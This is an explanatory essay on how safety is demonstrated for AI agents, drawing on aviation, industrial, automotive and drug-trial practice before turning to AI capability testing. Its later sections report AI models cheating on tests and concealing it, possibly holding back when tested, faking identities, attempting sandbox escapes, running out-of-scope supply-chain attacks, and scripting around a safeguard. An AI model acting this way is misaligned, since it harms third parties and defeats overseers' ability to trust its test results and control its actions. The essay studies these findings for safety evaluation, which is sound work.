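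A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Both aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had done so because of a single faulty sensor. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and its false reading indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

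Daniels and Tudor hold that the software implemented its requirements correctly, but that the requirements were unsafe. No single fault is allowed to be catastrophic, yet one sensor could have so much influence because of how engineers classify failures before testing. They base a failure's severity partly on what the pilots are expected to do next. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command, so it classed the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. A major failure is allowed to happen about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and a single fault is allowed to cause it.

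The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It found that the accident pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in the hazard assessments. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by producing the unwanted nose-down movement, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and other alerts, so the pilots faced a harder emergency than those in the simulator.

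This is probably the most instructive aviation failure for accident testing. Boeing tested a relevant scenario and got a reassuring result, but it simulated one consequence of a fault without the fault itself, so the other consequences were missing. The hospital agent's testers could make the same mistake by deleting a server's files to see how the agent responds. In a real disk failure, the same server might also send 300 error messages, some of them false.

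In 2007 the National Research Council argued, using airline pilots as an example, that if a safety claim depends on people acting in a certain way, the evidence should include the probability that they will do so. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Its 2024 guidance allows analysts to assume that pilots will carry out a corrective action if they will recognise the warning and their workload is not excessive, although specialists must review this and may need to confirm it in a simulator. If the probability cannot be estimated, it is safer to depend less on the action. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, recommends removing the hazard by design where possible and not relying on pilots as the main protection.

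The panel also noted that Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later modified it for flight at low speed with the nose high. This turned a relatively mild function into a much more aggressive one. The 737 dates from 1967, and the rules allow a manufacturer modifying an approved aircraft to assess only the areas affected by the changes. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. In its covering letter, the panel added that compliance with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

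After the first crash, the FAA required operators to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moves. This measure again relied on the pilots, and a second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. The second was that MCAS could reset and issue its command again, so a crew might have to counter it repeatedly.

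The person who approves the hospital's mass deletions is a similar weak point, especially when many requests arrive during a real emergency.

### Counting the hours software has already run

Industrial plants use software to shut down a process or open a valve when something goes wrong. The international standard for such controls, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates. The standard mostly recommends development methods, as aviation does, and doesn't require developers to show that their software achieves the permitted rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call this an apparent oddity.

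The standard also describes a statistical option for existing software. If a program has run long enough elsewhere without a failure, its supplier may try to claim that it is "proven in use". For a control that runs continuously, Level 3 means less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes 30 million failure-free hours. The standard's table sets the figure at 300 million, enough to support the strict end of Level 3's range, one failure in 100 million hours. Running continuously, 10,000 copies of the program would accumulate those hours in about three and a half years, compared with about 34,000 years for a single copy.

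Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case, in which a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at Level 3. They do not dispute the arithmetic, but they set conditions that few such logs could meet. They require that somebody would have noticed any failure, and that the software starts each run from a known state, since otherwise earlier events could affect later results. They cite Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup to help generate random numbers.

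The new use must also present the software with exactly the same range of inputs, in the same proportions, as the old one. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "similar" is not enough. For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The old logs would not include that combination, because maintenance does not count as normal use. If the combination occasionally arises by chance in the new plant, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

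The supplier also cannot be sure it knows what the inputs are. The developer of one moderately critical program had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Requiring identical inputs seems too strict for some claims. If the maintenance combination turns up in one run out of 100,000, it can add at most one in 100,000 to the failure rate per run. That could invalidate a claimed failure rate of one in 10 million but would hardly affect a claim of one in 1,000. However, a client who has never heard of the maintenance mode cannot estimate how often it will appear.

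An AI developer might similarly claim that a model is ready for a hospital because it has handled a billion conversations safely. Few of those conversations would have involved administrator access, and users would not have reported every failure. Conventional software with a good record has failed in a new setting. The National Research Council recounts that the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance program was dependable, but when engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, its assumptions about its surroundings no longer held and the system failed catastrophically.

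Daniels and Tudor would abandon these statistics in nearly all cases. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. This is a good argument against relying on elapsed time but a weaker one against sampling, because a tester who sets the clock to a random date for each test has a 95% chance of hitting 29 February within about 4,400 tests. But the tester has to realise that the date might matter, which is the same problem as with the GPS signal.

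The two authors recommend mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements, and more effort on the requirements. One of them works for a company that sells tools for such proofs, and their paper reports a trial of the company's product. In that trial, human reviewers and two software tools all found the same 48 planted errors. The company's tool was much faster and found one more error that nobody had planted. The trial is therefore better evidence that the tool saves time than that it improves safety.

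Littlewood and Strigini returned to this dispute in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), about twenty years after their original paper. They considered its basic message still valid, and they were discouraged that requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the one at Sizewell B.

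Engineers still disagreed about whether to use probabilities at all. Some thought it infeasible to put a probability on design faults and wanted better development practices instead. Others used arguments like Littlewood and Strigini's to defend the existing rules. They said aviation was right to certify software without trying to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, because nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They see a benefit when a probabilistic analysis shows only limited grounds for confidence before release, because people can then decide openly whether to accept the risk, relax the requirement or not use the system.

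They would put much more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim about a failure rate, because such a claim is never certain. On this view, good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, not evidence for a particular failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the same distinction when it starts from the probability of no fault.

They also point out that they never proposed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, though other writers had often credited them with one, usually one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They consider it absurd to apply a single limit to every system. Faster computers had already made much longer tests feasible, but the doubt then became whether the simulated environment and the method of judging the results could be trusted.

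### Driving without a death

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked out the equivalent problem for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the true death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

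A commercial fleet is much faster. If 3,000 cars each cover 50,000 miles a year, they reach 275 million miles in under two years. But they drive those miles among the public, after somebody has decided that they are safe enough. Changes to their software also weaken the case for adding the miles together.

Regulators have therefore turned to scenarios. UN Regulation 157, first adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h the car travels about 19 metres before braking starts. The model is used to calculate which cut-in collisions a careful driver could avoid, and the automated system has to avoid those too.

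Within one type of scenario, this provides something like the severity scale for nuclear fuel casks. A system that copes with a car cutting in 20 metres ahead should cope with the same manoeuvre at 30 metres. The scale does not extend to other types of event, many of which occur on city streets.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case, which an independent assessor reviews. The standard provides long lists of hazards to consider, but no list of tests to pass and no required failure rate. The developer must also choose measurements that would show after release if part of the safety case was wrong. The UN forum responsible for Regulation 157 has moved in a similar direction with a broader regulation on automated driving, which it scheduled for adoption in June 2026. That regulation includes a safety case, an audit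 of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and monitoring of cars in use.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why monitoring matters. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the edge of the road, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the designers had not provided for a person trapped under the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. The automatic cut-off for the hospital's agent could go wrong in the same way.

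### Side effects too rare for a trial

Medicine regulators do not expect a trial to reveal every serious side effect. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, the 1994 international guideline ICH E1 suggests that about 1,500 people should receive the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 who take it for six months and 100 who take it for a year. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of the 1,500 suffers could still affect up to one patient in 500. A side effect that appears only after a year's use could affect up to 3% of patients without being seen in the 100 people who took the drug that long.

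A trial would need 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Even then, doctors might not recognise the case as a side effect, since one person in a group that large could easily have developed the same illness without the drug.

The main problem with thalidomide was the lack of proper study in pregnancy, not the size of its trials. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in West Germany in 1961. More trial participants of the same kind would not have helped, but the risk was high for women who took the drug during a few critical weeks of pregnancy, so even a modest study of such women might have revealed it.

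Governments responded with stricter trials and with systems for collecting reports after approval. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects, began in 1964. Trials and reporting systems work together, as they did with RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that the United States licensed in 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. After release, doctors reported more cases, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one infant in 10,000.

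The next two rotavirus vaccines each went through a trial with more than 60,000 infants. Surveillance had identified the harm to look for, so the companies could run trials large enough to detect it. An AI developer could similarly use incident reports to turn each new kind of accident into thousands of simulations before the next release.

### Numbers, processes and releases under watch

Aviation regulators certify hardware against numerical failure limits, because engineers can measure and combine the failure rates of its parts, but they certify software by the process used to develop it. IEC 61508 sets a numerical failure target for the whole safety function, though in practice the software in it usually qualifies by its development process. The rules for automated driving combine set scenarios with a review of the developer's safety argument and process. Medicine regulators rely on measured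 rates for common side effects and on monitoring after release for the rest. Aviation and driving regulators also monitor what they have approved, but they rely more on preventing the first accident.

Monitored release is tolerable only if the early harms are limited, somebody notices them and the product can be withdrawn in time. A drug usually harms patients one by one, and a doctor can stop prescribing it. The hospital agent might meet these conditions if the harm is a short loss of access to records. The developer could start with ten hospitals that together have about 1,500 emergencies a year. A year without failures there would put the upper confidence bound on the failure rate at one in 500 for real emergencies in similar hospitals.

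The same plan would not work for a faulty update that erases the backups at all 200 hospitals on one night, because the first report would arrive after the damage was done. The developer could install each update at one hospital first and wait, which would give people time to react before the harm spread. Even that would fail if the fault depended on a date, as in Daniels and Tudor's example, because every copy would reach 29 February at the same time.

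## Whether AI tests find the capabilities that are there

Releasing the hospital agent to ten hospitals first is a sensible precaution only if the developer knows roughly how much harm it could do there, which depends on what the agent can do. Developers have to discover a model's abilities by testing, and their tests often miss some.

### What a low score assumes

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the agent cannot break into the pharmacy's dispensing machines. Its testers give the agent a proxy task, breaking into a similar machine in a laboratory, and the agent fails. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind the step from that failure to the claim:

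1. The testers have considered every route by which the agent could reach the machines.
2. An agent that fails in the laboratory has no other way to succeed in the pharmacy.
3. The testers drew out everything the agent can do.

They think a developer might be able to justify all three for misuse, where testers need only outdo the likely attackers. The developer can give testers a version of the model without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model, so the safety claim also depends on the developer's computer security.

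For a model that acts against its developer's intentions, testers would have to find the true limit of its abilities, because there is no human attacker to serve as a benchmark. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that testers have found that limit.

Ordinary accidents fall between these cases. An agent that makes a mistake while repairing a server has no reason to hide an ability from testers, but no attacker's skill limits what it might discover by chance. Freezing the agent's setup makes the third assumption easier to defend, though only for that setup.

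Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, with justifications that outside experts review. This would take little effort and could expose gaps such as the missing laboratory machine. They also want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. This is a much larger demand, because they believe developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so the rule could stop a project regardless of its test results.

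### A ceiling with a margin

A developer can reply that it does not need to find the exact limit of a model's abilities. It can draw out as much ability as it can, measure how far the model still is from a dangerous level, and claim only that nobody is likely to get the model to that level before the next tests.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR had already judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control, and it regarded the new model as part of that incremental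 development.

A wide margin can absorb some underestimation of a model's abilities. If a model became dangerous when it could complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of work, that threshold would be 27 times the top of METR's range. If a better harness doubled the model's horizon and a second improvement doubled it again, the threshold would still be nearly seven times as long.

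Testers also have to put in effort comparable to an attacker's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, quotes one policy under which testers should take into account the resources available to people who might misuse the model. It gives the policy 75% on this point, partly because the developer does not specify what those resources are.

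Developers often look for a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one and give them time to react. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this margin is reliable, because the two abilities might appear together and a new elicitation method could improve both at once. In their example, a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on tasks involving software flaws fourteenfold.

The developer's reply seems right in principle, but a margin is convincing only if it is larger than the gains better elicitation tends to produce. Several recent studies have measured those gains.

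### How much better elicitation adds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

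The next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, received very different scores on the same day under two different harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. A tester who used only the standard harness at that setting would have badly underestimated the model.

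The news site TNW also mixed up the harnesses. Its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defends its standard settings as the fair way to compare models. ARC Prize has a good case for that purpose, but the higher score matters more for a safety claim that a model lacks a capability, because users and attackers can choose the better settings.

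OpenAI investigated because the low score seemed wrong and a higher one would make its model look better. A low score on a test for a dangerous ability is good news for the developer, so its staff have less reason to look for a fault in the harness. A developer could correct for this by requiring testers to investigate every surprisingly low score.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), by an independent researcher, compares three harnesses across five models on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. It reports that the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points when attempts affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. One harness had different tools from the other two, so the way each harness organised the work may not explain the whole difference.

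Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured harnesses on the harder tasks, while GPT-5.5's score on those tasks varied by only 6 points. Starace also cites a 2025 study in which stronger elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on a software repair benchmark from 33% to 62.2%. A developer therefore cannot assume that dependence on the harness will disappear as models improve.

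Models can also fail because they run out of time. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models far more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than testers usually allow. The models could also revise and resubmit their answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report these average gains from raising the limit:

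| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
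| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The small gain on TerminalBench is less reassuring than it looks, because the extended limit was only about 1.4 times the usual one.

McFadyen and colleagues therefore also measured whether scores were still rising at the extended limit:

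growth = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2

This measure is the number of points a model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. Growth below one point is counted as weak, which means that doubling the tokens added less than 0.3 points. All six models were above that level on TerminalBench. So were all ten models in a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, even at 50 million tokens. The agent would need to hack to break into the dispensing machines, and these tests did not reach the limit of the models' hacking ability.

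A score that stops rising is some evidence of a ceiling, but only for that way of using the model. On HealthBench, allowing more tokens than the usual limit made almost no difference, but letting models revise their answers raised their success rate 14 points above that of their first attempts. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earliest, and most newer ones kept improving. Tests with a fixed token limit may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

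*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a test configuration. Any certificate for the hospital's agent should state at least the harness, the token limit and the number of attempts.

Harnesses may affect a model's conduct less than they affect its abilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a large study of safety benchmarks, found that harnesses made little difference once the question format stayed the same, according to Starace's summary. It also warns that multiple-choice questions could give a misleading picture of what a model knows about dangerous subjects.

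### When the scoring decides the answer

How testers score an attempt can matter even more than the harness. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

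If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it discards them, the estimate rises to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and the upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

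Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the work as intended, but it is less cautious when testing what harm the model could do. If a hospital agent deletes records through a bug in the approval rule, the records are still deleted. However, counting every cheat as a success exaggerates the model's ability, because most real tasks have no hidden answer to find.

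Even so, METR did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that neither this model nor its two smaller versions reached the lower "High" threshold.

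The verdict may well be correct, but the test did not establish it. With the hypothetical danger level of 160 hours, the first estimate leaves a fourteenfold margin and the third leaves none. The argument that worked for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max requires a measurement that varies less with the scoring rule. METR also warns against treating its evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

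### A laboratory trial that found no significant effect

Many researchers worry that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Models do well on written biology tests, but making a virus also takes practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps with the laboratory work too.

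In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants worked alone on safe stand-ins for the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

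The researchers chose the main measure, or primary endpoint, in advance. It was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

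This result does not show that AI made no difference. The interval excludes an increase of more than 2.62 times, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, but it does not exclude a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work was much harder than they expected.

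Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should not treat a statistically insignificant difference as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers first state the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and then check whether the data exclude it. Hong and colleagues' result would exclude a fivefold increase but not a twofold one, and doubling the number of people able to make a dangerous virus would surely be worrying.

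Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying. A trial would need about 440 people in each group to have that chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the primary endpoint would have been in a larger trial.

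The trial also does not show what a more skilled user could achieve. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined attacker might prepare for months. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants avoided some of the difficulties an attacker would face.

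The result is also limited because most of the sessions took place before newer models were available. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, so it was not relying on a claim that they lacked the ability.

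Trials take months, and developers may release several models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a formula to earlier trials that predicts from benchmark scores how much a new model would help people. Researchers could use these predictions to judge when a new trial is urgent. But fitting a formula with several benchmarks requires many trials, and Hong and colleagues found that models with strong benchmark scores did not help novices much.

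Vaccaro and colleagues also propose that researchers check whether results on one safe task predict results on similar tasks. They say results on the first task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on the others. This standard would be useful for choosing proxy tasks, but it seems too weak for ruling out a catastrophe, since up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

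### What red teams report

A red team may find a danger that routine tests miss, but if it finds none, the result is hard to interpret without knowing what the team tried. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Some had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers could be experts, members of the public or other AI models. In some exercises, people with limited time kept using the kinds of attack that succeeded easily, so they may not have tried harder ones.

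Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Developers had no common standard for reporting what a red team did. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". Their sample was small and relied on what companies chose to disclose.

Developers have since put more emphasis on attack success rates, but these can be hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one type of attack succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request for the first type and picked the one most likely to count as a success, but generated only one reply for the second. If a system gives a harmful reply once in 100 attempts, it has a 98% chance of giving at least one in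 392, so the measured success rate could be 1% or 98% depending on how many replies the testers generate.

The requests themselves may be poor tests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about using adult dating apps. Only one of ten requests in its political category clearly broke the policy the researchers were testing. Refusing such requests does not show that a model would refuse dangerous ones.

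Testers often use another AI model to judge the replies, which introduces further errors. If the true rate of harmful replies is α, the measured rate will on average be:

measured rate = (share of harmful replies the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

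The problem is worse for rare harms. If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag 1% of replies from a system that never gives a harmful reply and about 1.1% from a system that gives one in every 1,000. Testers would have to check the flagged replies by hand to tell the systems apart.

Vaccaro and colleagues add that many exercises stop as soon as a model produces harmful text, without checking whether anyone could use it. Red teams also rarely compare the model's help with what people could find through a web search. Hong and colleagues' trial included an internet group for that comparison, which is one reason it is more informative than a list of failed attacks.

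Red-teaming can still be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that aim only to find examples of bad behaviour, since a single success proves that a weakness exists. A developer who cites a red team's failure to find weaknesses as evidence of safety should report who the testers were, what access and time they had, how many independent attempts they made, and how they performed on a positive control.

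### Tests that a model recognises

Models can sometimes recognise a test or hold back during it, so a negative result may show only how the model acts when it recognises a test. Repeating the same test will not correct this error.

Training a model on human demonstrations may bring out an ability it is holding back, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't demonstrate a skill that no human has.

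METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

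## Simulated accidents with AI agents, and accidents during tests

Even a perfect capability test would show the hospital only what its agent could do to the pharmacy's dispensing machines. To find out what the agent might do by accident, testers give it a job, arrange for the job to go wrong, and record everything it does that nobody asked for. In 2026 several AI developers and testers discovered that agents had acted against real companies and people during tests.

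### How to build an accident scenario

A simulated accident needs a task for the agent, such as restoring a failed records server before the morning shift, and a scope, which is a list of the machines it may touch. It also needs a way for the agent to exceed that scope, such as a password for the pharmacy's network in an old file. The simulation must be realistic enough for the agent to treat its actions as real. The testers also need rules for scoring actions that nobody requested.

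An agent that can finish its task within the permitted scope has little reason to go outside it, so testers may make the task impossible within that scope. Anthropic did this with a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking game in which the player has to retrieve hidden information from a practice network. The only solution was outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. A second AI system, the auditor, ran the simulated environment, wrote other people's messages, and tried to draw out misbehaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

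Anthropic also built two other scenarios. In one, the model could finish an ordinary coding job only by crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the enclosed environment that is supposed to contain its actions. In the other, it could win a hacking exercise only by attacking a simulated version of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These are the shares of runs in which some of the models overstepped:

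| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking game | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |

A good result in one scenario did not reliably predict good results in the others. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking games. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the games but far worse in the sandbox. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.) A developer who ran only the Hugging Face scenario would have found no failures in any of these models.

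That clean result still has some value because Anthropic had a positive control, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored to get a high score). This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, so the scenario can detect at least one kind of dangerous model.

None of these percentages is a forecast of harm in use. Anthropic thinks they are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor pushes for misbehaviour. It also doesn't know how often people in ordinary use give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions. The hospital could use its own records to estimate how often its agent would face such a task. Suppose one emergency in 50 has no solution within the agent's permissions, and the agent oversteps in 30% of those. With 150 emergencies a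 year, it would overstep about once a year. The tests would not have shown this if all 500 simulated emergencies had a permitted solution.

### An attack that nobody requested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a scenario of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. The tests took place entirely in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says the testers also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. That summary would have made the permitted routes look unpromising.

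In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people install and that was outside the scope of the exercise. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If there were 48 runs, the upper confidence bound on GPT-5.5's attack rate is 6%, so its result is hardly evidence that it is less prone to these attacks than Sol. The difference between Astra and Sol would be much harder to attribute to chance.

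AISI then stated explicitly that the model could act only on local systems named in the instructions. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so an ambiguous rule cannot explain all the failures.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person would presumably have refused, so the automated reply may account for part of the 29.2%. But hospital technicians also send hurried, vague answers during an emergency. The hospital's testers could vary the reply to see whether the agent waits for a clear yes.

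By contrast, OpenAI's own tests found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious flags for Astra, about one per 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol. The flagged cases included changing a script to get around a safeguard.

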